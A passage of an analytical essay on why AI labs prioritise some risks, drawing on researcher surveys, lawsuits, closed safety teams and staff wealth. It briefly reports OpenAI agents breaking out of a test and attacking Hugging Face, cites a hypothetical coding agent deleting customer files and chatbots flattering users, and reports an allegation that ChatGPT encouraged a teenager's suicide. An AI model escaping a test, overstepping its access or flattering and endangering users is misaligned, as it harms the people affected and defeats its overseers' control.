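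These founders held the belief before their companies had anything to sell, so revenue from those companies did not create it. But they also chose to build the technology they feared. They usually argue that someone would build it anyway, so careful people should get there first. This reasoning is convenient for anyone who wants to run an AI company, and it doesn't follow from the severity argument. Yudkowsky accepts all of that argument and campaigns to stop the technology, most recently in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book with Nate Soares.

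Hinton took another route, becoming alarmed after decades of work on neural networks, when he was already wealthy and famous. According to Brauner and Chan, rapid progress over the previous five years convinced him that AI could broadly surpass human abilities such as persuasion and planning within five to 20 years. His forecast changed in 2023 even though he was still as protected from layoffs and wrongful arrest as before, which fits the severity view better than Whittaker's account. But a shorter forecast also meant a higher chance that he himself would die in an AI catastrophe, so his case doesn't rule out self-interest.

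### Who joins and who leaves

A lab whose founders fear extinction can disproportionately attract people who share that fear, without persuading anyone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of 100 qualified engineers fear extinction. If half of those 10 apply but only a tenth of the others do, the lab will have 5 worried applicants and 9 others. More than a third of its applicants will fear extinction, compared with a tenth of qualified engineers.

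This kind of sorting can be very strong. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at an event at Harvard. Before the event, the median attendee put the chance that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment at around 50%. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. The wording differed slightly and AI had advanced a lot between the two surveys, but much of the gap probably reflects who chose to attend.

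Selection can also operate among a company's leaders. Christiano already feared a permanent loss of control when he joined OpenAI's board and safety committee in September 2026. That same week Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic. In a post that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces, he wrote that AI's builders "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that senior people sound calmer in the press than in private. If he is right, the fear is sincere, at least among the colleagues he knew. But his resignation left Anthropic with one fewer worried employee, just as the Amodeis' departure had taken several from OpenAI. How such departures affect a lab's outlook depends on who replaces the people who leave.

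Concern now extends well beyond the founders. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, warned that AI could advance beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing that advance. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. The statement doesn't mention extinction. It also can't show what the typical lab employee thinks, because employees who disagreed had no opposing statement to sign.

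### Whether people who know the arguments worry more

If ideas drive concern, people who know the safety arguments should worry more than people who don't. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics, for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* He asked how well they knew certain terms from the safety literature and whether they agreed with nine statements about AI. 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name.

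The people who knew the least about AI safety were the least worried. Field also asked how well people knew the term "scalable oversight", which means ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Among those who knew it fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

The relationship is weaker than these percentages suggest. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so each statistically accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. About 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers who did came from the fellowship program that funded the study. These researchers knew the terms and were worried, as one would expect given their choice of career, so even a handful could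 have strengthened the correlation.

Field also ran an experiment that could have helped separate cause from effect. He randomly assigned participants one of four short readings. Three warned about advanced technology, including a piece by Russell and a vivid scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a Wired article that mentioned neither extinction nor human-level AI. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance. The experiment was limited, since reading an excerpt for five minutes is much weaker exposure than spending years on LessWrong, and only 87 people continued past the reading. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that hearing the argument is enough to persuade skeptics.

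Grace and colleagues, who work mostly with the research group AI Impacts, surveyed a much larger sample of 2,778 researchers in October 2023, all of whom had published at leading AI venues. They asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

| Researchers | Median estimate |
|---|---|
| Working in academia | 5% |
| Working in industry | 5% |
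| Had thought little about smarter-than-human AI | 5% |
| Had thought a lot about it | 9% |
| First degree from North America or Europe | 5% |
| First degree from Asia | 10% |

Researchers in industry and academia were about equally worried, which counts mildly against the exposure view because companies usually pay better than universities. But "industry" here covers far more than the labs, and professors are also fairly safe from wrongful arrest.

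The higher estimate among people who had thought more fits the severity view, but the finding is not robust. When Grace and colleagues asked about the long-run effects of human-level AI, the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both groups. But another table in the paper reports that, on the same question, 71% of those who had thought a lot put that probability above 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. The two sets of figures can't both be right, because if 71% of a group answers above 10%, its median must be above 10% too.

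The figure for Asia is hard to explain if the fear came entirely from Yudkowsky, Bostrom and their followers, most of whom lived around Oxford and San Francisco. Researchers with first degrees from Asia also put the date when machines would outperform people at every task 11 years earlier than the others did. They may have arrived at a similar worry through their own forecasts.

Worry could also lead people to the ideas. Grace and colleagues warn that people may think a lot about the subject because it already concerns them. Likewise, researchers who find talk of AI takeover silly have little reason to learn its vocabulary. This could produce Field's correlation even if the arguments had never persuaded anyone. A better test would follow students for several years, starting before they encounter the arguments, and record whether the reading or the worry came first.

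In the summer of 2024, a larger survey asked over 4,000 researchers to name the one thing that most worried them about AI, and only 3% named existential risk. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), which reports the results, criticizes the AI Impacts survey for treating researchers as forecasters and for hiding how uncertain and varied their views are. The two surveys' results are compatible, since someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about misinformation. But a person who followed the severity argument strictly would find that hard, so many researchers probably don't rank risks that way.

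O'Donovan and colleagues also found that people's main worries varied with what they expected AI to become. About half of the respondents thought that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches human ability in every area, was inevitable. Of these, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed, and 2% named hype, compared with 10%. Karanam, a member of the team, adds in the summary *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure was about the same in academia and industry.

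Opinion may have shifted since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier development. But researchers can want to slow development without ranking extinction first. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose their top three concerns for 2025 to 2030, and the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 27% of lists.

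### Who shaped the ideas

Critics can accept that ideas shape the labs' priorities and still ask whose ideas they were. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes a community that formed around effective altruism, the study of existential risk, and longtermism (the view that influencing the far future is a moral priority). The paper examines the community's online forums, career advice, forecasts, research and prize competitions, and argues that they reinforce one another. For example, a forum post might persuade a student to worry about existential risk, a career adviser might steer her toward a research grant, and her paper might then give the next student another reason to worry. Members also take jobs in companies, universities and policy organizations, where they bring the community's assumptions to colleagues who may not know the original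 debate.

In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres (2024) argue that seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, inspired the race to build artificial general intelligence. The acronym stands for these movements, which they trace back to twentieth-century eugenics. Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism", was also president of the British Eugenics Society. In their account, people who promise an AI utopia and people who fear an AI apocalypse belong to the same tradition. Gebru and Torres would prefer engineers to build systems with narrow, well-defined purposes, because engineers can test those systems properly.

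Given this history, personal exposure could affect companies' priorities through the ideas their developers inherit. Most of the early writers on AI risk were educated men in rich countries, and their sheltered lives may have influenced which dangers they chose to theorize about. A developer who grew up poor and joined a lab in 2026 could then inherit priorities that reflect those writers' sheltered lives. But shelter can't be the whole explanation, since equally sheltered people disagree about the risk.

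Defenders reply that an idea's origin doesn't settle whether it is true. Karl Pearson was a committed eugenicist, and Field measured AI experts' opinions with Pearson's correlation coefficient. The coefficient is safe to use because anyone can check the mathematics. Nobody can check an estimate of extinction risk in the same way, so outsiders must rely more on the judgment of the people who make it, which makes the history of their community relevant. If a thousand people are worried because they read the same book, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the book's argument.

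The defenders' reply also does not explain why labs adopted the belief. Even if Bostrom's argument is sound, the people who took it seriously may have been those who had little else to fear.

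## The view that commercial and legal incentives set the priorities

According to the commercial view, the need to satisfy customers, investors and regulators determines which risks a lab prioritizes, whatever its founders believe. A lab works on a risk when doing so improves the product, keeps the company out of court, satisfies a regulator or builds its reputation. If this view is right, replacing a lab's whole staff with people who had grown up poor, or who had never encountered Nick Bostrom's work on existential risk, would hardly change its priorities.

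### Safety work that pays

Some alignment research makes a model good enough to sell. A language model that has only learned to continue text is a poor assistant. When OpenAI's researchers asked GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced similar requests, such as one to explain gravity. Christiano and other safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had published a possible remedy in 2017. They showed people pairs of video clips of a simulated robot, asked which clip looked more like a backflip, and trained the robot on about 900 answers.

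In 2022 OpenAI used the same method on GPT-3. Contractors ranked the model's answers, a second model learned to predict the rankings, and OpenAI then trained GPT-3 to produce answers that the second model scored highly. Evaluators preferred the retrained model to the original even when it had less than a hundredth as many parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in a similar way later that year. Christiano feared losing control of advanced AI, and his research also helped OpenAI build a very successful product. An outsider who saw only the budget for such work could not tell whether the company funded it to reduce that risk or to improve its products.

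Other safety work earns a lab no money this year, such as learning to supervise systems smarter than people or testing whether a model can help design a pathogen, and the testing may delay the model's release. If commercial and legal incentives set priorities, labs must do this work because of the law or their reputations. A 2025 California law requires large AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk. It covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. But Anthropic and OpenAI had published such plans in 2023, so they didn't start because of this law, though they may have hoped to avoid stricter rules.

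Labs have weaker commercial reasons to work on many distributed harms. The insurer buys a model partly to save on wages, so a lab that prevented the layoffs would remove a selling point. The laid-off clerks would also struggle to sue the lab, because replacing workers with software is usually legal. Someone arrested after a false match will probably sue the police rather than the lab. Discrimination in hiring is a partial exception, because the software vendor may be liable as well as the employer. In 2024 a federal judge in California let a job applicant pursue a discrimination claim against Workday, which sells software that screens candidates.

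Studying the harms of a product already on sale can also create evidence against the company that makes it. In 2021 a former Facebook employee, Frances Haugen, leaked internal research on Instagram, including a slide with the claim that the app worsened body image issues for one in three teenage girls. Dozens of US states sued Meta in 2023 and cited the company's internal research. A cautious lawyer might conclude that a company should avoid such studies. A paper about controlling a future superintelligence is safer to publish because it identifies no victims and no faulty product. Labs therefore have a reason to favor research on distant catastrophes even if their staff care equally about every harm. This incentive is weaker when the research involves testing today's models, since a court could ask why a lab released a model that had helped its testers with a weapon.

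### Whether warnings of extinction sell AI

Some critics think that warnings about extinction are good for business. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that investors need to believe they are buying an extraordinarily powerful technology, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could kill everyone. AI that could wipe out civilization could presumably also do routine work, such as answering customers' emails. When Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he wrote that his colleagues' fear was "not a marketing stunt". Serazio replies that the danger can be real and talking about it can still help sell AI, "intentional or not".

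That last concession makes the argument more plausible but less useful for explaining labs' priorities. If a warning works as advertising only by accident, we can't tell from that effect why someone issued it. Advertising could shape priorities if people at a lab noticed that warnings attract money and then issued more of them. It could also do so if labs that issue warnings raised more money and outgrew labs that don't, even if everyone who issued the warnings was sincere.

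In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball argues that technology companies cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and now seem to believe it themselves. He also complains that journalists who covered Coxon's resignation assumed that the people who build AI know best. That complaint is fair, since skill at building a model doesn't make someone good at forecasting its effects on the world. But the myth can't fully explain the industry's fear of AI, because Legg and Altman were warning about AI before their companies had anything to sell.

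A lab can also advertise its caution. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic courts business customers by emphasizing its concern for safety. A bank may only want a model that doesn't leak account details, but a lab's reputation for worrying about extinction could still help the lab win the contract. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), an Anthropic spokesperson says the company wants safety to be "something on which AI companies compete". If this plan works, the founders' beliefs will produce revenue, so the severity view and the commercial view will predict much the same behavior.

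Many technology leaders with much to gain from AI have dismissed the risk. Jensen Huang ran Nvidia, whose chips power most large models, and was perhaps the biggest winner from the AI boom. In 2023 he told the *New Yorker* that AI was "no different than how microwaves work". Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped in 2018. Satya Nadella, chief executive of Microsoft, which had already invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, said in 2023 that he was not at all worried about artificial general intelligence arriving.

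According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, went further and met Musk in 2014 to persuade him to tone down the warnings, because he didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world. Asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, Zuckerberg replied "more hysterical". He evidently expected talk of extinction to bring regulation rather than customers.

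Altman's public tone also became more cheerful as OpenAI grew. In November 2023 he said he didn't think everyone would go extinct, and an essay he published in September 2024 didn't mention extinction. OpenAI raised $6.6 billion the following month. But by September 2026 he was supporting a slowdown.

These examples are strong evidence against the claim that the technology industry as a whole spreads fear for profit. They are weaker evidence about young AI companies, because Amazon and Microsoft had other things to sell, while a startup without a product may need a dramatic story to attract investors and recruits. The advertising claim is therefore most plausible for the labs' early years.

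### What the warnings cost

Labs' warnings have also given their opponents material for lawsuits. On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division, asking a San Francisco court to stop them from developing or releasing new models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes the companies' leaders at length. Altman said in 2015 that AI would probably end the world but that there would be "great companies" in the meantime. Amodei put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at about 25%. The complaint also quotes a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity" and a more recent statement by Zuckerberg about keeping superintelligence under human control.

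The plaintiffs argue that the companies are breaking California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with property such as computer systems (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The companies' quoted statements about extinction help the plaintiffs argue that the companies knew about the danger and carried on. The suit may fail, but the plaintiffs would have had less to quote from a company that had never mentioned extinction.

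Labs face a suit for continuing to build AI, but calling for a slowdown carries a legal risk too. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes an antitrust suit that accuses those companies of coordinating to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers.

Anthropic had a simpler legal motive for the warnings in the prospectus for its stock market listing. US law requires companies that sell shares to tell investors about important risks, and shareholders can sue a company that hides one. Anthropic wrote that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The prospectus's risk section is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

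The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, finds that the company's prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly, plays down the danger and tries to sound as normal as possible. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had spoken more bluntly, putting the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The prospectus's mild wording suggests that Anthropic did not expect fear to sell its shares. But lawyers vet every line of a prospectus, so it is a poor guide to how the company advertises elsewhere.

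The legal duty to disclose risks can also help plaintiffs. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The company filed an amended prospectus on November 10, and the nonprofits cited its insurance warning in their complaint two days later.

Speaking out also carries political risks. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that Anthropic warned investors that its public positions could lead to investigations, selective enforcement of rules and worse treatment in government contracts or staff visa decisions. Anthropic still expects to keep speaking out, which is some evidence of sincerity, since silence would probably cause it less trouble with this government. But it has built its name on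 safety and hired many people because they cared about it, so it could lose staff and customers by going quiet. The legal and political consequences also came years after the founders began issuing warnings, so they aren't evidence of what the founders expected to gain at the time.

### Which teams the companies closed

What companies do with their safety and ethics teams is better evidence than what their leaders say. The exposure view suggests that companies would cut teams working on distributed harms and protect those working on dangers that developers share. The commercial view suggests that any team is at risk if it delays a product or embarrasses the company. These are some of the best-known cases:

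| Date | Team | Main concern | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | Google's Ethical AI | Bias and other present harms | Both leaders lost their jobs, but the team continued |
| March 2023 | Microsoft's ethics and society | Harms from new products | Microsoft laid off the remaining members |
| May 2024 | OpenAI's Superalignment | Control of superintelligence | OpenAI dissolved it after its leaders resigned |
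| October 2024 | OpenAI's AGI Readiness | Readiness for far more capable AI | OpenAI disbanded it |
| February 2026 | OpenAI's mission alignment | Making sure AI benefits everyone | OpenAI moved its staff to other teams |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's Preparedness | Catastrophic risks | OpenAI denies reports that it disbanded the team |

Google's dispute with Gebru concerned a paper on the dangers of large language models, which Google already used in its search engine. Google said she had resigned. Two months later, it fired her co-leader, Margaret Mitchell, accusing her of moving confidential files out of the company. Mitchell had been searching her own emails for evidence about Gebru's treatment. Personal conflict played a part, but the paper also criticized a technology that Google wanted to build and sell.

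Commercial pressure is easier to see at Microsoft. Its ethics and society team shrank from about 30 members in 2020 to about seven by late 2022. That autumn a vice president told staff that Nadella and the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers. The team had warned that an image generator could damage artists' livelihoods. Microsoft laid off the remaining members during wider job cuts, though it kept a separate office that writes its rules for responsible AI. Two months later Scott signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. The rush to release products is enough to explain the cuts, though a critic could cite Scott as an example of asymmetric exposure.

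At OpenAI, teams working on catastrophic risk did no better. The company launched its Superalignment team in 2023 and promised the team a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. Several insiders later said the team never received that much. Jan Leike, one of its two leaders, wrote when he resigned that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI also fired one of the team's researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak. He said he had shared a harmless document about safety with outside researchers.

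The changes continued in 2026, when OpenAI moved the seven employees on its mission alignment team elsewhere and made the team's leader "chief futurist", according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. In July OpenAI merged its safety teams into research under a vice president of research and safety, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left. Stan (2026) notes in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that this was the second such merger in less than two years.

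The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the company's agents broke out of a test and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, but OpenAI told Constantin that the team still existed (*OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026). In both accounts, separate leaders handle subjects such as biological and cyber risk, and nobody appears to have lost a job. Dividing the work this way could weaken it if no single group can see how the risks fit together. It could also help, because a safety researcher who works beside the engineers may hear about a problem sooner.

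OpenAI usually moved people to other teams, while Microsoft laid them off, so catastrophic-risk researchers may have fared better as individuals. But the closures can't establish how catastrophic-risk or mission teams fare across the industry, because all four in the table belonged to one company and journalists rarely report that a team has kept its budget. Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product and now employs more than 5,000 people, although former employees told Nolan that it had sometimes struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture.

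OpenAI's leaders reorganized or closed one team after another, which shows that sharing a danger doesn't guarantee that leaders will protect the teams that study it. A defender of the exposure view could reply that labs create these teams out of fear but decide which ones to keep for financial reasons. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, seems to accept something similar. According to City AM, Marks, who was speaking for himself and not for Anthropic, said that the people building AI think it could wipe out humanity, and he named commercial pressure as one reason companies continue anyway.

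### Lawsuits over teenagers

Lawsuits can also lead a company to give a harm higher priority. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies that it caused his death. A week after the suit, the company announced parental controls, which it released by the end of September. It also said it would estimate users' ages and give anyone who seemed to be under 18 a more restricted version of ChatGPT.

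Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, had already made similar changes after being sued. Megan Garcia filed the lawsuit in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son's suicide. The company introduced a separate model for teenagers that December and, in November 2025, barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters.

The timing fits the commercial view best because the threat of damages suddenly increased in August 2025, while developers' personal exposure and the arguments about which risks are worst did not suddenly change. Politicians, regulators and newspapers were also paying more attention. In September, the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, demanded information from OpenAI, Character.AI and five other companies about how their chatbots affect children.

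Other explanations are possible. OpenAI said it had already been working on how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, and news of Adam's death may have shocked its staff into moving faster. Many developers also have teenage children, and money can't reliably protect them from suicide, so the exposure view doesn't clearly predict that developers would neglect this harm. But Adam's parents alleged that OpenAI's software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. If so, the company had relevant data months before the lawsuit, and ignorance doesn't fully explain the delay.

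Those flags also show why a company might hesitate to monitor harm, because a company that had never scanned the messages could not have faced that allegation. But OpenAI continued to publish research after it was sued. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations that included explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A company already in court may look better if it can show that it is measuring the problem and improving.

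Lawsuits work best when someone can identify a victim, a product and a connection between them. Raine's parents had their son's conversations with ChatGPT, but the claims clerks might have only a letter from their employer that might not name the lab. Liability is therefore likely to make labs prioritize some distributed harms but not others.

### Harms that separate the three views

Extinction is a poor test of why labs choose their priorities, because all three views can explain why a lab would put it first. Other harms separate the explanations better:

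| Kind of harm | Example | Exposure view predicts | Severity view predicts | Commercial view predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe but not shared | A foreign government uses AI to find and imprison a minority | Little attention | A lot of attention | Little, unless courts, regulators or customers object |
| Shared but mild | Chatbots flatter everyone who uses them | Some attention, because developers use chatbots too | Little attention | A lot if users complain, little if they enjoy it |
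| Costly to the product | A coding agent deletes a customer's files | Little attention beyond what developers suffer as users | Little, unless the same fault could cause a catastrophe | A lot of attention |
| Harmful to no human | AI models suffer, if they are able to | No attention | Some, if staff think the suffering could be real and widespread | Little, unless it affects recruitment, reputation or sales |

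These predictions assume that each influence acts alone, which will rarely happen. All three views can be partly true of the same lab. Its founders may start a safety team because they fear human extinction, and customers who want a dependable model may pay for that team to grow. If none of the staff has been wrongly arrested, nobody may think to ask how the model could mislead a police officer. The lab might start asking after a lawsuit, and an outsider could easily mistake its legal motive for new concern about the people harmed.

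## How exposed developers are to each harm

The exposure view assumes that developers have little to fear from job loss, discrimination and surveillance. Job loss doesn't seem to fit this assumption, because AI already does more of a programmer's work than of almost anyone else's.

### Job loss

In March 2026, economists at Anthropic published a measure of occupational exposure called "observed exposure". They start with a US government database that lists the tasks in about 800 occupations. A task counts as covered if an earlier study judged that a language model could make it at least twice as fast to do, and if enough people already use Anthropic's model, Claude, for it at work. Tasks that Claude does alone get full weight, and tasks it only helps with get half. The economists then average the results for each occupation, weighting each task by its share of working time.

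Suppose a programmer spends half her time on code that Claude can write alone, 30% on debugging with its help and 20% in meetings. Her score would be 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0, or 65%. In the real data, computer programmers had the highest score, 75%, followed by customer service representatives. Occupations that employ 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, scored zero.

The ranking partly reflects who uses Claude. Crane and Soto (2026), two economists at the Federal Reserve Board, note in *AI and Coder Employment* that computing occupations accounted for more than a third of Claude queries in an early dataset, while only 4.2% of ChatGPT prompts in another study concerned programming. The 75% figure also applies only to "computer programmers", who held 0.29% of US jobs in 2022, compared with 1.37% for software developers. Most lab engineers are probably classed as software developers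 or computer scientists. Across all computing and mathematical occupations, Claude covered 33% of tasks, although models could in theory speed up 94%.

A high exposure score does not necessarily mean layoffs. Anthropic's economists found no clear rise in unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers since late 2022. They did find that people aged 22 to 25 were starting jobs in exposed occupations at a 14% lower rate than in 2022, though the drop was barely statistically significant.

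Crane and Soto studied employment directly, using a monthly household survey to track occupations in which programming is an important skill. Coder job growth might have slowed only because the industries that employ coders slowed, so they calculated how coder employment would have changed if coders had remained a constant share of each industry's workforce. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, coder employment fell behind that benchmark. It kept growing, but annual growth was about 3 percent lower than before. AI is an obvious possible cause, but a US tax change that took effect in 2022 also made coders more expensive by forcing companies to deduct software development costs over several years instead of at once.

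Some developers at AI labs worry about their own jobs. In August 2025 Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. On average they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier, although more than half said they could fully hand over no more than a fifth of it. One said it felt like "coming to work every day to put myself out of a job". Another was optimistic in the short term but expected AI eventually to "make me and many others irrelevant". Anthropic doesn't report how many staff shared these fears, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to reply. The answers weren't anonymous, so staff had some reason to sound cheerful to their employer, and the gloomy answers are probably sincere.

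### What lab staff own

Anthropic admits in the same study that its engineers are in a "privileged position", with early access to new tools and fairly stable work. Many of them have also been rich since the company's shares began trading on November 19, 2026.

Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*, reports from Anthropic's securities filing that employees had about 1.8 billion options to buy shares at an average price of $2.91, and over 1.1 billion other share awards. At the offer price of $83, the options were worth about $144 billion and the other awards about $91 billion. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million*, reports a similar total of $232 billion, or roughly $44 million for each of 5,300 employees.

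The figures for how this wealth is divided among the staff are estimates, mostly from Hill, an investment firm. *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A.* (Fore, 2026) cites Hill's estimate that 598 employees, not counting the founders, hold at least $100 million each. CNBC put the number at 400 or more. Cameron reports Hill's estimate that up to 2,800 employees hold over $10 million. If so, nearly half of the staff hold less than that, and the typical employee has closer to $10 million than to $44 million. Much of this wealth is still on paper. Employees could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day and can sell another 35% after the company reports its 2026 earnings.

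Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, reports that each founder holds about 240 million shares, worth nearly $20 billion at the offer price. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their stakes, which would still leave each with about $4 billion. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that a special class of share will let the founders largely run Anthropic indefinitely. The people at Anthropic with the least to fear from a layoff therefore also set its priorities, as the exposure view requires.

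Anthropic may be an extreme case. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025. Google DeepMind's staff receive shares in Alphabet, which makes most of its money from advertising. But a few years of such awards would protect most people from losing their homes.

### Two programmers and the same automation

A hypothetical programmer earns $120,000 and has $60,000 saved. She works at a firm that writes software under contract, the industry that employs about 40% of American coders according to Crane and Soto. A hypothetical engineer at Anthropic earns $400,000 and owns $10 million in shares. A new model can do most of both jobs, so each has a 20% chance of being laid off. If laid off, either would spend nine months looking for work and earn 20% less for the next five years. The salaries, savings and odds are invented, but the value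 of the shares follows the rough estimate for a typical employee.

| | Contract programmer | Lab engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Nine months without pay | $90,000 | $300,000 |
| Five years at lower pay | $120,000 | $400,000 |
| Total loss if laid off | $210,000 | $700,000 |
| Expected loss at a 20% chance | $42,000 | $140,000 |
| Total loss compared with wealth | 350% | 7% |

The lab engineer has more to lose in dollars. But she could replace her whole salary, before tax, by selling 4% of her shares a year, while the contract programmer might run out of savings before finding another job.

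The engineer has more to fear if AI fails to replace programmers than if it succeeds, because her shares may also gain value from the automation that eliminates her job. If the new model raised Anthropic's share price by 10%, she would gain $1 million, which is more than the layoff would cost her. If the model disappointed, her shares could collapse just as her employer began cutting staff, while the contract programmer would probably keep her job.

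This doesn't apply to everyone at a lab. An engineer who joined in October 2026 missed most of the rise in the share price and may have to stay for years before she owns much stock. If she also supports relatives or is repaying student loans, she has more in common with the contract programmer than with a colleague who joined in 2022.

### Discrimination

Labs publish too little to show how many of their developers belong to groups that AI systems treat worse. US law requires companies with at least 100 employees to give the government a count by sex, race and job category, but lets them keep it private. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish a regular breakdown, though Google did until 2024. In its last report, women made up about a third of all staff and about a quarter of technical staff. White and Asian people each made up about 45% of its US workforce, and Black people just under 6%. Google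 didn't give separate figures for DeepMind, whose developers may differ in makeup from Google's workforce as a whole. Six men and one woman founded Anthropic.

Figures on nationality are even worse. MacroPolo, a research group, studied researchers with papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. Among top researchers working at US institutions, 38% had earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. The sample includes university researchers, and where someone studied is only a rough guide to citizenship. In 2025 an investor posted what he said was a leaked list of 44 people on Meta's superintelligence team. Half of those listed were from China and three-quarters were immigrants, but Meta didn't confirm the list. No comparable list exists for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

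These numbers suggest that Crawford's phrase "affluent white men" describes the industry's leaders better than its staff. In government tests, the face-matching software that British police use wrongly matched Asian faces far more often than white ones. If Google's figures are typical, a large share of lab engineers belong to a group with a much higher error rate. A high salary can limit the harm from a false match but can't prevent one.

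Money protects people better from some AI harms than from others. A lab engineer may never apply for a job through screening software or need a loan that an algorithm could deny. But she still relies on doctors who use software, and anyone with a photograph of her can make a fake sexual image of her. A personal connection to a company's owner doesn't necessarily protect someone either. In January 2026 Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Elon Musk's children, sued his AI company xAI, alleging that people had used its chatbot Grok to make sexualized images of her.

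### Surveillance

Citizenship probably affects a developer's exposure to surveillance more than income does. An American citizen at a lab in San Francisco can criticize the government online without risking deportation, but a colleague on an H-1B visa for skilled foreign workers has to be more careful. In March 2025 Axios reported that the State Department would use AI to find foreign students whose social media appeared to support Hamas, so that it could cancel their visas. That December the department began asking H-1B applicants to make their social media profiles public for review. Losing a job is also more serious on this visa, because the worker generally has up to 60 days to find a new sponsor or leave.

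Staff outside the US face other risks. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress passed in 2008, lets US agencies collect foreigners' messages without an individual warrant but bars them from deliberately targeting Americans or anyone inside the country. A British researcher in London lacks that protection. She may also work at King's Cross, where Google DeepMind has its offices. The estate's owner ran facial recognition on two street cameras there from 2016 to 2018, and the public only learned of it in 2019. In China, the government has reportedly told leading AI researchers to avoid traveling to the US, and some employees of the AI company DeepSeek have reportedly had to hand in their passports.

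Chinese nationals at American labs can face suspicion from both countries. Yao Shunyu, a Chinese physicist, left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in 2025. He attributed about 40% of his decision to Anthropic's description of China as an adversary.

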